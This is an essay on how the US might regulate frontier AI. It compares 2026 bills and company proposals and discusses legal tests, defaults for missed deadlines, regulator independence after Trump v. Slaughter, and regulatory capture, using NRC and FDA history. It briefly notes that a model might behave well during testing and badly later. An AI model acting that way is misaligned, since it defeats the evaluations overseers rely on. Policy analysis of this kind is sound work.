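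A general-purpose model has no single claimed effect, so evidence that it writes good software wouldn't show the agency whether it can help make a virus. The test makes more sense for safeguards. If a developer claims that its safeguards keep novices from getting useful help with a pathogen, researchers could give one group the model and another group only ordinary internet access, set both the same harmless laboratory-planning task, and compare the results. The agency could require two such trials from separate teams. No comparable experiment exists for loss of control, since a model might behave well during testing and badly later.

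Both statutes make the applicant prove its case, so a reactor or drug is not approved if the evidence is thin. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, the Secretary must justify the order instead, and the model stays available if there is too little evidence to support one. As long as measurement remains poor, who bears the burden of proof may determine the outcome of more cases than the wording of the test does.

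The bill contains two tests. Licensed assessors would ask whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The test for an emergency order does not include benefits. The Secretary would ask whether there is a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident of a listed kind, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

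The first test has no upper limit on risk. A developer could argue that a model likely to speed up medical research by years justifies a considerable chance of disaster, and an assessor would have to compare two highly uncertain numbers. "Adequate protection" sets a minimum that applies however large the benefits are. Congress could use both tests, setting a fixed limit on the gravest risks and having the agency weigh harms against benefits below that limit.

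### Where drug-style approval fits

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether its system would suit AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with government licensing that depends at least partly on their results.

The incentive to produce evidence is the part of drug regulation that transfers most easily to AI. A drug company runs expensive trials because it cannot sell the drug without them. AI developers run safety tests too, but they choose the tests and can release a model whatever the results. A regulator that could refuse a license could find the evidence insufficient and wait for more, without needing to understand every model better than its developer does.

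Carpenter and Ezell found four areas where the fit is poor. The first is the product itself, because a developer can change a model's safeguards, tools and instructions overnight, so approval of the bare model might reveal little about the system people use. Harms from AI are also deeply uncertain. A drug trial can estimate how many patients will suffer liver damage because investigators know to look for it, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a new model could cause a catastrophe.

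The other two concern who is harmed and who is responsible. When a drug causes harm, it usually harms the person taking it, but AI can also harm people who never used the model, so informed consent and a doctor's prescription offer little protection. Several parties also share responsibility for AI. One company may train a model, another retrain it, a third build it into a product, and a customer connect it to a bank account. Approving the first company's work would not control what the others do with the model.

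The two did not rule out approval, but they recommended learning first from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods. This supports a gradual approach, in which the agency starts with reporting and required tests, then begins to require licenses only for risks it can measure. But if capabilities improve faster than the tests, an agency that waited for a mature science of evaluation might get its licensing power after the models that most needed licensing had arrived.

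### When the agency misses a deadline

A default rule settles what happens if the agency has not decided in time. Under the 1938 US drug law, for example, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless officials objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, and a new drug now can't be sold until the FDA approves it.

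The older default still applies at an earlier stage. A company may begin testing a drug on people 30 days after it files its plans, unless the FDA orders it to wait. The FDA's silence is therefore enough for a small, monitored trial but not for general sale.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could deploy a model without penalty if CAISI failed to finish evaluating it in time because it lacked staff or hardware. Even a completed evaluation could not block a release, since CAISI would only recommend safeguards and the developer would publish its response. OpenAI wants to keep an understaffed agency from becoming a barrier to new models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the capacity to keep up with every frontier release. Cutting CAISI's budget could therefore weaken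 oversight without any change to the law.

If a model instead could not be released until the agency decided, developers would have a reason to lobby for a well-staffed agency. But officials could block a product indefinitely by never deciding, without giving a reason that anyone could challenge.

The FRONTIER Act puts time limits on restrictions. A provisional order expires after at most 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding on the current facts. A restriction therefore lapses if the agency neglects it. This suits an emergency power, which officials might otherwise leave in place long after the danger had passed. It is less suitable for routine review, because a restriction can expire while the model is still dangerous.

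The FDA's two-stage practice suggests a compromise for AI. If the AI agency missed its first deadline, the developer could give the model to a limited group of monitored users but could not sell it to everyone. The agency could then be required to issue a decision with reasons by a second deadline.

### The cost of each mistake: an illustrative calculation

The right default and the right legal test both depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. An agency can release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. Let H be the cost of releasing a dangerous model, D the cost of holding a safe one, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. Releasing has an expected cost of p × H, and holding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. Holding is therefore better when

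p > D / (D + H).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose D is 1 and H is 99, meaning that releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one. The threshold is then 1/100, or 1 percent. Suppose also that 2 percent of models like the one under review are dangerous, and that the agency's test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones.

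In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe. The test flags 16 of the dangerous models and 98 of the safe ones, so a flagged model has a 16 in 114 chance of being dangerous, or about 14 percent. Of the 886 models that pass, 4 are dangerous, or about 0.45 percent. An agency that correctly weighs the harm of releasing a dangerous model against the harm of holding back a safe one holds a flagged model and releases one that passes.

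Now suppose the agency misjudges one of the costs. Officials who expect blame for a disaster but none for a delay might count only a tenth of D. Officials with a mission to promote the industry might count only a twentieth of H.

| How the agency counts costs | Threshold for holding | After a flag (14%) | After a pass (0.45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in full | 1% | Hold | Release |
| A tenth of D | 0.1% | Hold | Hold |
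| A twentieth of H | 17% | Release | Release |

In the last two rows, the test result makes no difference. The cautious agency holds every model and the promotional one releases every model, although both have the same evidence and test. Money spent on better evaluations would be wasted on either agency unless the tests became far more accurate, so the mandate matters as much as the science. A statute that mentions only safety pushes an agency toward the second row, and one that also makes it responsible for the industry's growth pushes it toward the third.

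On the same numbers, the default after a missed deadline should be to hold the model, because its 2 percent risk before any test is already above the 1 percent threshold. Releasing it untested has an expected loss of 1.98, compared with 0.98 for holding it. Running the test and following the result lowers the expected loss to about 0.49. If only 0.5 percent of such models were dangerous, the risk before testing would be below the threshold and release would be the better default.

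The calculation treats a hold as permanent, but a two-week delay does far less harm than a ban and would be justified at a much lower probability. The calculation also depends on the agency knowing how accurate its test is, and for the gravest risks no one has seen enough dangerous models to measure that. People who disagree about the 2 percent will also disagree about the decision, even if they share values.

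### Why Congress separated promotion from safety

The Atomic Energy Commission is the standard example of an agency with both jobs. The 1954 act directed it to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to protect the public from that industry's accidents. By the early 1970s many people doubted that it could do both. At hearings on emergency cooling systems that began in 1972, engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations the commission relied on. Critics accused its leaders of playing down such doubts to avoid delaying new plants.

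The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave the NRC the licensing and safety work and moved research and development to a new body that later became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC didn't have to answer for how many reactors were built, which removed the pressure to discount H but also left the agency little reason to count D. When a reactor design waited for years, the delay hurt the company and the customers who bought dirtier or more expensive power, but not the NRC's officials.

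Congress partly reversed course with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission statement. The new statement had to commit the agency to licensing efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The Act left the legal test of adequate protection unchanged. In January 2025 the commission adopted a mission of "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

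President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order on NRC reform, in which he accused the commission of guarding against remote risks without weighing the drawbacks of such caution. The order told the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and to reconsider its model of the harm from low doses of radiation. It also called for final decisions on new reactors within 18 months and set a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a proposed amendment, continues in this direction with a title on nuclear licensing that contains new hearing procedures and deadlines.

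Neither change proves that the 1974 split was a mistake. A regulator can consider the harm caused by delay without being responsible for the industry's success. Telling it to avoid unnecessary delay addresses that harm, but giving it a target for the number of plants brings back the conflict that Congress tried to remove. A president can also change the regulator's emphasis without changing the statute, and its ability to resist depends largely on who can dismiss its head.

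AI proposals have paid little attention to this history. The FRONTIER Act would put the new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department, whose founding statute requires it to "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce. CAISI is already there, which is a good practical reason for the choice. But the Secretary who could suspend a model would also be responsible for helping American companies sell AI abroad. If Congress puts the regulator there, it could at least bar the Secretary from considering export sales or market share in a safety decision.

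### The 2026 proposals compared

Anthropic and OpenAI published their proposals within days of each other in June and disagreed about the most important power, that of blocking a release. Anthropic's framework would let the government block or deter a deployment that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, while OpenAI would leave every release decision to the developer. Legislators could begin with a lighter version of Anthropic's framework and strengthen it as the tests improved. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote that safety advocates, including his company, had long concentrated on modest steps such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, and that these were no longer enough. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called for mandatory testing for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

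OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted some federal preemption of state law. OpenAI wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework was in place, while Anthropic wanted this only if the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties in the areas it covered, including transparency, audits and incident reports. This restriction was aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

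On the same day that Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, another bipartisan group in the House proposed a "kill switch" bill. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported that the bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the Department of Homeland Security would hold this power, and the test would be whether a system was capable of "catastrophic harm". This test would cover more models than a test of imminent risk, because a model that could design a weapon but had strong safeguards might not pose an imminent risk. The department would have to build its own expertise or borrow it from CAISI.

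By November the bills had become stronger. Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19 and said the full text would follow, Targeted News Service reported. The revision would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, which answers the complaint that the July bill gave an Under Secretary large duties but hardly any institution to carry them out. On the same day, three House members published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act (Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff followed with the MONITOR Act.

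*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ most on whether a developer may release a model by default. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before every release of an advanced model, so the agency could stop a release by doing nothing. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

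| Proposal | What triggers government action | Strongest power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Public release of the most capable models | Recommend safeguards | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Deployment with a significant risk of catastrophe | Block or deter deployment | Anthropic |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend development, internal use or deployment | Rep. Trahan |
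| "Kill switch" bill, July | Capability for "catastrophic harm" | Shut the system down | Law360 |
| Amodei's principles, November | Risky training, and use of a much stronger model to build the next | Block training | Amodei |
| SAFE AI Act draft and revised FRONTIER Act, November | Evaluation of advanced models | Block dangerous models | Hashim and colleagues |
| MONITOR Act, December | Every release of an advanced model | Refuse approval | Hashim and colleagues |

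Proposals from two senators fit this comparison less well. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, introduced a bill in 2023 with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar under which companies would certify their own compliance with Commerce Department standards. The bill concerned AI in sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure. A frontier regulator that took the same approach would only check paperwork unless it also had the power to test models. Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a moratorium on new data centers. This would slow every developer that needed more computing power without requiring an official to judge whether any particular model was dangerous, but it would also hold back safe models.

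### The case against a licensing agency

Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have long argued against making innovators ask for permission. They say existing law already covers much of the harm people fear from AI, including fraud and defective products, and courts can respond to actual injuries instead of guesses. They also argue that licensing protects large companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff, from the startups that might replace them. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, made the last point more bluntly when he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December.

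The NRC authorized no new nuclear reactor construction between its early years and 2012, a gap that opponents can point to. Licensing was probably one of several causes. Even the agency's defenders accept that its reviews were slow and expensive, but utilities had begun canceling reactors in the 1970s because electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected and construction costs soared.

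Supporters answer the startup argument by pointing to the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. A company has to spend $1 billion before the middle tier applies, so the heavier duties would not apply to a small firm building an app on someone else's model. This reply is good but incomplete, because a well-funded challenger could reach the $1 billion threshold just as it began to compete with the leaders, who would already have staff who knew the regulator.

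Sacks's charge raises the question of who writes the standards. A broad coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen also warned against letting AI companies set their own rules, in a September letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). But the coalition drew the opposite conclusion from Sacks and wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. A company's support for a rule is a good reason to check what the rule would cost its competitors, though it does not show that the rule serves the company.

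Relying on courts after the fact works best for harms that are limited and traceable, such as those from a defective product, because a court can make the company pay for them. No court could undo a pandemic, and the damages could exceed everything the developer owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter the worst risks too little. Cato's position is much stronger for ordinary harms, such as those from a chatbot's bad financial advice, and none of the main frontier bills would license that kind of use.

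The United States did not have an open market in frontier AI in 2026, although critics also tend to compare a licensing agency with one. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House's "SI Force" had set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, and they described the MONITOR Act as in effect formalizing the administration's existing approach. A statute with a written test and a time limit could give officials less discretion than they have now over a developer that already needs the government's goodwill to release a model.

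## Independence from the government of the day

A written test offers little protection if the official who applies it can be fired for applying it honestly. For most of the twentieth century, Congress addressed this by barring presidents from firing the leaders of certain agencies without good cause. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not do this for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud. The Court's reasoning probably applies to any federal AI regulator with real powers.

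### Why legislatures shield regulators

The main reason to make a regulator independent of the government is what economists call credible commitment. A government may make a promise sincerely and later have something to gain by breaking it. Suppose it promises investors that a power company may charge enough to recover the cost of a new plant. Once the plant is running, politicians can win votes by forcing prices down, because the company can't move the plant elsewhere. Investors foresee this and don't build. They have more reason to believe the promise if politicians cannot dismiss the regulator that sets the prices.

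The same problem would arise in frontier AI. A developer that spends a year on safeguards loses out if the White House then waives the requirement for a rival with better connections. An approval is also worth less if the next administration can withdraw it to punish a company it dislikes.

Legislatures also want to protect technical judgment. An engineer who can't be fired for finding that a reactor's emergency cooling would fail has less reason to soften that finding. In her dissent in *Slaughter*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that Congress wanted commissions that no president could use to punish enemies or reward allies.

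The democratic objection to protecting regulators from dismissal is that voters can't dismiss them either. Chief Justice John Roberts made this central to his majority opinion. When one president answers for the agencies, he wrote, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He added that an agency shielded from the president is still subject to politics, because it often becomes more obedient to Congress. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring, wrote that William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner appointed in 1925, seems to have owed the post more to party loyalty than to expertise. Gorsuch added that even technical experts nearly always have to trade one value against another when they make policy.

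The case for independence is stronger for some of an AI agency's decisions than for others. Estimating the chance that a model could help someone make a pathogen is a technical task, but deciding how much medical research to hold up because of that chance is a political one. Congress should settle as much of the political question as possible in the statute, because that makes it easier to defend shielding the people who estimate the risk from political pressure.

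### The formal tools

Congress has usually combined several protections:

- **A multi-member commission.** With five members, as at the FTC and the NRC, one appointment rarely changes the agency's direction.
- **Staggered terms.** NRC commissioners serve five years and their terms end in different years, so a new president has to wait to replace a majority. Federal Reserve governors serve fourteen.
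- **Partisan balance.** No more than three NRC commissioners may belong to the same party, as Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026) explains.
- **Removal protection.** The FTC's statute lets the president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".
- **Control of the budget.** The Federal Reserve lives mainly on interest from its own assets. The NRC needs an appropriation from Congress every year, and the White House budget office reviews its request first.
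- **Control of litigation.** The FTC can file its own civil suits. Many other agencies depend on Justice Department lawyers, who work for the president and may decline to bring or defend a case.

Several of the other safeguards depend on removal protection. Sotomayor pointed out that a president who can fire commissioners at will can get around a partisan-balance rule by dismissing everyone from the other party, and can cut a long term short whenever it becomes inconvenient. President Trump dismissed both remaining Democrats at the FTC in March 2025.

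### Formal and actual independence

The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi built the best-known index of regulators' formal independence. It scores a regulator from zero to one based on what its statute says about the status of the agency's head and board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organization, and its regulatory powers. Across western Europe, Gilardi found more formal independence in economic fields such as telecommunications and electricity than in social ones such as food safety. This fits the theory of credible commitment, since companies in those economic fields invest in networks they cannot move.

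An agency's statute may be a poor guide to how it behaves. Martino Maggetti examined sixteen western European regulators in 2007 and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's age and its ties with regulators in other countries also mattered. But Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop found in 2013 that agencies with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent in practice.

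In a 2015 study of more than 700 senior appointments in sixteen countries, Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to be appointed to agencies with more formal independence. Politicians apparently take more care to appoint allies when they know they can't give orders later. Legal protection therefore seems to help, but an AI statute that limited dismissals but set no rules for appointments would invite the same response. Congress could, for instance, require appointees to have relevant expertise and bar recent campaign staff.

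The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a recent American example of the gap between formal and actual independence. In February 2026 it appeared to have the same formal powers as a year earlier (Camacho, 2026, *How the NRC lost its independence*). But three current officials, speaking anonymously, said that it made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Department of Energy, and sometimes at their direction.

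### From *Humphrey's Executor* to the Hanson dismissal

The legal protection that the NRC relied on dates from the New Deal. President Franklin Roosevelt fired Humphrey, a conservative Republican FTC commissioner, without alleging any of the causes for removal listed in the FTC's statute. Roosevelt had good reason to think this was lawful, because the Supreme Court had held in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that presidents may remove executive officers at will. Humphrey sued but died during the case, and in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Court ruled for his estate. It reasoned that the FTC's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" and so lay outside the president's executive power. Congress later created dozens of agencies on that assumption, including the NRC.

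Trump moved against this arrangement in February 2025 by signing Executive Order 14215. The White House's regulatory review office had historically not examined independent agencies' rules. The order required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to submit its rules and guidance so that the office could decide which were significant enough for a full review, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker for Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026). The order also required agency staff to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law.

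NPR's *Trump tightens control of independent agency overseeing nuclear safety* (2025) describes a change in how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes rules. Commissioners had voted on draft rules on the public record and given their reasons. Under the new process, they would vote in closed session and send the draft to the White House, which would have up to 90 days to review and change it. The votes would become public only when the rule was final, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the White House had altered a safety requirement. The NRC told Camacho that the president would decide if it and the review office could not agree.

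The review also slowed the administration's own agenda. Commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion power in May 2025. It went to the White House in July and was still there in February 2026.

On June 13, 2025, a White House personnel official emailed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, saying his position was "terminated effective immediately". NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reports that the email gave no reason, although the statute required cause for removal. A White House spokesperson said that organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". Hanson, a Democrat whom Trump had first appointed in 2020, had a term running to 2029. No president had fired an NRC commissioner since the agency opened in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory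 Commission*.

Some of the criticism came from people who wanted more reactors, including the American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that promotes nuclear technology. It warned that arbitrary removals created uncertainty that could delay new plants. This is the credible-commitment argument, made on behalf of the industry the president was trying to help. The commission's Republican chair, Ho Nieh, later rejected claims that its independence was under attack, according to E&E News' *'Not under attack': NRC chair dismisses claims of Trump interference*. Nobody has shown that the changes have made a particular reactor less safe, but accidents are so rare that such evidence would take years to appear.

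### What the Supreme Court decided

On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled six to three that the limits on removing FTC commissioners violate the Constitution, and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in one president, that officers who carry out the laws use that power on the president's behalf, and that the president must therefore be able to dismiss them. The majority identified three kinds of executive power at the FTC: making binding rules, enforcing them through in-house proceedings, and suing in federal court.

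The decision formally covers only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar protections. Those protections are now on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) goes further and describes the NRC as a normal executive agency, with no exception for nuclear safety. An AI agency that could write rules or suspend a model would use the same kinds of power as the FTC, so a clause protecting its head from removal without cause would very likely fail in court.

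The Federal Reserve kept its protection in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four. The Court refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor accused of mortgage fraud, while she challenged her dismissal. The majority held that the president must give a governor notice and a chance to answer, and that "cause" sets a substantial threshold. It justified the exception by noting that early Congresses had kept the First and Second Banks of the United States free of full presidential control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court may look for similar founding-era precedents when it considers other agencies. There are no such precedents for nuclear power or AI.

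The majority also left open whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officers, whom an agency's head appoints, or ordinary civil servants. The dissenters thought the majority's logic threatened both.

### What Congress can still do

Congress can still require Senate confirmation and make an agency follow certain procedures before it acts. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural laws of this kind. It adds that Congress could set a quorum (a minimum number of members who must be present) or require more than a bare majority of votes.

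Suppose Congress creates a five-member AI commission that needs four votes to act and can have at most three members from one party. The four-vote rule prevents the president's party from acting alone, but it also means that the commission can't act if the president dismisses the two minority members. If developers may release models unless the commission objects, the dismissals stop the commission from regulating releases. If developers need its approval, they can't release new models until the president and the Senate fill a seat from outside the president's party. Developers will then press for an appointment, though the president could still choose a friendly independent.

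Another approach would separate measurement from enforcement. In *Slaughter* the majority accepted that Congress may create independent bodies to assist with its own work, and that some powers "of an investigative and informative nature" might not be executive. Congress might therefore set up an office, whose staff the president could not remove, to evaluate models and report its findings, while a removable official decides how to act on them. The president could still ignore the findings. The office would also need access to models, and if it could force developers to hand them over, a court might decide that it was executing the law.

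Congress could also be more careful about how much power it delegates. Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much authority had it known that presidents would control them. Taking power back is hard because a president can veto the repeal, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both houses. Congress could avoid this by putting an expiry date on an AI agency's strongest powers, so that they lapse unless it renews them.

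Oversight also remains, though it comes later and with less force. In September 2026 senators wrote to Nieh about a revision of the NRC's rules that covered 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. They demanded the justification for each significant change and all formal staff objections within 15 days (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Such a letter can put pressure on an agency but does not suspend a rule.

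*Slaughter* concerns only the federal government. A state can still protect its regulators from its governor if its constitution allows it, although New York chose to put its AI office in a department whose head the governor nominates.

### The FDA's reputation

The FDA's commissioner has never had legal protection from being removed by the president, and the agency has spent nearly all its history inside a larger department. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter attributes the agency's autonomy largely to its standing with doctors, scientists, drug companies and members of Congress. After Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market, politicians who overruled the agency's reviewers risked being blamed for the next disaster.

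This protection worked in the autumn of 2020. The FDA had drafted guidance asking makers of covid vaccines for about two months of safety data, which made authorization before the November election unlikely. The White House held up the guidance, but FDA officials published the criteria anyway in papers for an advisory meeting, and the White House then gave way. Several manufacturers had already pledged not to seek approval early, since a vaccine that people distrusted would have been of little use to the companies.

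But reputation is a weaker barrier than law. In 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA's decision to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. In 2025 Peter Marks, the agency's top vaccine official, resigned under pressure from a later health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A new AI agency would also have no reputation to draw on in its first years, when its decisions would probably be most controversial.

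### Separation from promoters: Japan and the European Union

International nuclear law addresses regulators' independence from promoters of nuclear energy more directly than their independence from politics. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires an "effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. It relies on peer review among its members and sets no penalties.

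Japan had joined the convention, yet its nuclear safety agency was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, an investigation commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made and found that the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had effectively captured its regulators. In September 2012 the government replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and it belongs to the environment ministry only for administrative purposes. The law also restricts senior staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, because officials who expect to return have a reason to please their future bosses.

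The new authority has used its freedom. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. But it has still faced pressure. In 2023 it approved new rules on aging reactors by four votes to one, as part of a government plan to run some plants beyond 60 years, and some commissioners who voted in favor complained about being rushed. Because the vote was public, people could at least see the disagreement.

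The EU's AI Office would not meet the nuclear convention's standard. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models and also funds computing centers to help European AI companies grow. The office's enforcement powers, including the power to fine, legally belong to the Commission and have been in effect since August 2026. The Commission also writes the guidelines on how it interprets the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that these guidelines do not bind courts but carry weight because the Commission is the only enforcer.

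The office is better protected from national governments. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so a French or German minister who wanted to help a local developer could lobby them but not give them orders.

A scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers, provides another check. The panel advises the office on evaluation methods and can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then use its powers but does not have to, though ignoring an alert would be embarrassing if the model later caused harm. The Commission also selects the panel, which gives it some influence over how often the panel issues alerts.

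### Whether a US agency can be independent

In September 2026 Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that this fairly describes the law after *Slaughter*. Every agency proposal, whether from Bernie Sanders, John Thune or the Treasury, ultimately relies on a federal official whom the president can fire. Gadinis concludes that the standards should come from somewhere else.

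One proposed model for an independent AI standards board comes from accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and they ran it themselves for about 25 years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognize its standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 reformers separated the board from the industry that paid for it. Its members became full-time, left their firms and drew salaries from a foundation. In 2009 a monitoring group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments, but no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require these standards, and the United States has a similar board of its own. An AI board of this kind would set requirements for frontier developers, and auditors would check compliance.

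The history only partly supports Gadinis. The club reformed because a government agency had something to withhold, and the president can probably now dismiss the SEC's commissioners at will too. Private boards also yield to political pressure. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of Congress threatened to legislate if the American accounting board did not relax its rules on valuing troubled assets, and the board relaxed them within weeks. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) favors a private board on the FINRA model because presidents couldn't remove its members, but it accepts that the board's rules would need government approval to become legally binding. An official who can be dismissed would therefore still decide whether the rules took effect.

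Defenders of a public agency reply that a president's power to fire its head doesn't make the agency's decisions lawful. The head must still follow the statute's procedures, work with career staff, explain decisions on the record and defend them in court. The Supreme Court strengthened the last of these checks in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), when it told judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves instead of deferring to an agency's. The Regulatory Review argues that a president can therefore no longer choose the most convenient plausible reading of "adequate protection" and expect judges to accept it.

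This worked in the contraceptive case, but slowly. On the day Sebelius overruled the FDA, its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, said publicly that the science supported wider sales. In 2013 a federal judge relied on that record, called the secretary's decision politically motivated and ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions. This took more than a year, long enough for developers to release several generations of frontier models.

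The other constraints look weaker after what happened at the NRC. Camacho reported that its staff shrank by more than 10 percent in the year after Trump took office, through buyouts, resignations and dismissals. The administration has also moved to reclassify many policy-related civil service jobs across the government so that it can dismiss the people in them more easily. The commission's public votes on draft rules had been a matter of practice, which the White House could change with an order. If Congress wants a record of an AI agency's reasons and dissents, it should require one in the statute.

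Courts are also much better at stopping an agency from acting than at making it act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A president who wanted to protect a favored developer might only need the regulator to do nothing. If a model could not be sold without a written safety finding, the head of the agency would have to sign a document that a court could examine.

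## Independence from the companies: funding, staff and self-regulation

A developer may get lenient treatment even without the president's help, because the agency that oversees it will depend on the industry for information, and perhaps for its budget and recruits too. Any of these dependencies can lead to regulatory capture.

### How capture works and how to prove it

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known explanation of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A rule that keeps out competitors can be worth a fortune to a few companies while costing each customer only a few dollars, so only the companies lobby. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit.

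Companies can gain influence over an agency through the fees they pay it and through campaign donations to the politicians who control it. But capture does not require money. Officials who can't test a claim themselves tend to rely on the company's account of it, and those who hope for a job in the industry may avoid making enemies there. The legal scholar James Kwak has described "cultural capture", in which regulators adopt the industry's outlook because they admire its people and move in the same circles. This may be the hardest kind of capture to prevent in frontier AI, where evaluators and developers often trained in the same university departments and worked at the same companies.

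Capture is much easier to allege than to prove. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss ask an accuser to show three things: what policy would have served the public, that the actual policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this shift and plausibly caused it. With California's SB 53, for example, the shift is easy to document, but people disagree about whether the audits dropped from the bill would have served the public.

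Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still worth having. Abolishing the agency makes sense only under strong capture.

The main study of capture in AI policy is still an early one. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information. The experts worried mostly that capture would produce weak rules or none, whereas Stigler worried about rules that protect incumbents. The interviews are evidence of what informed people believed was happening, and would not meet Carpenter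 and Moss's standard of proof.

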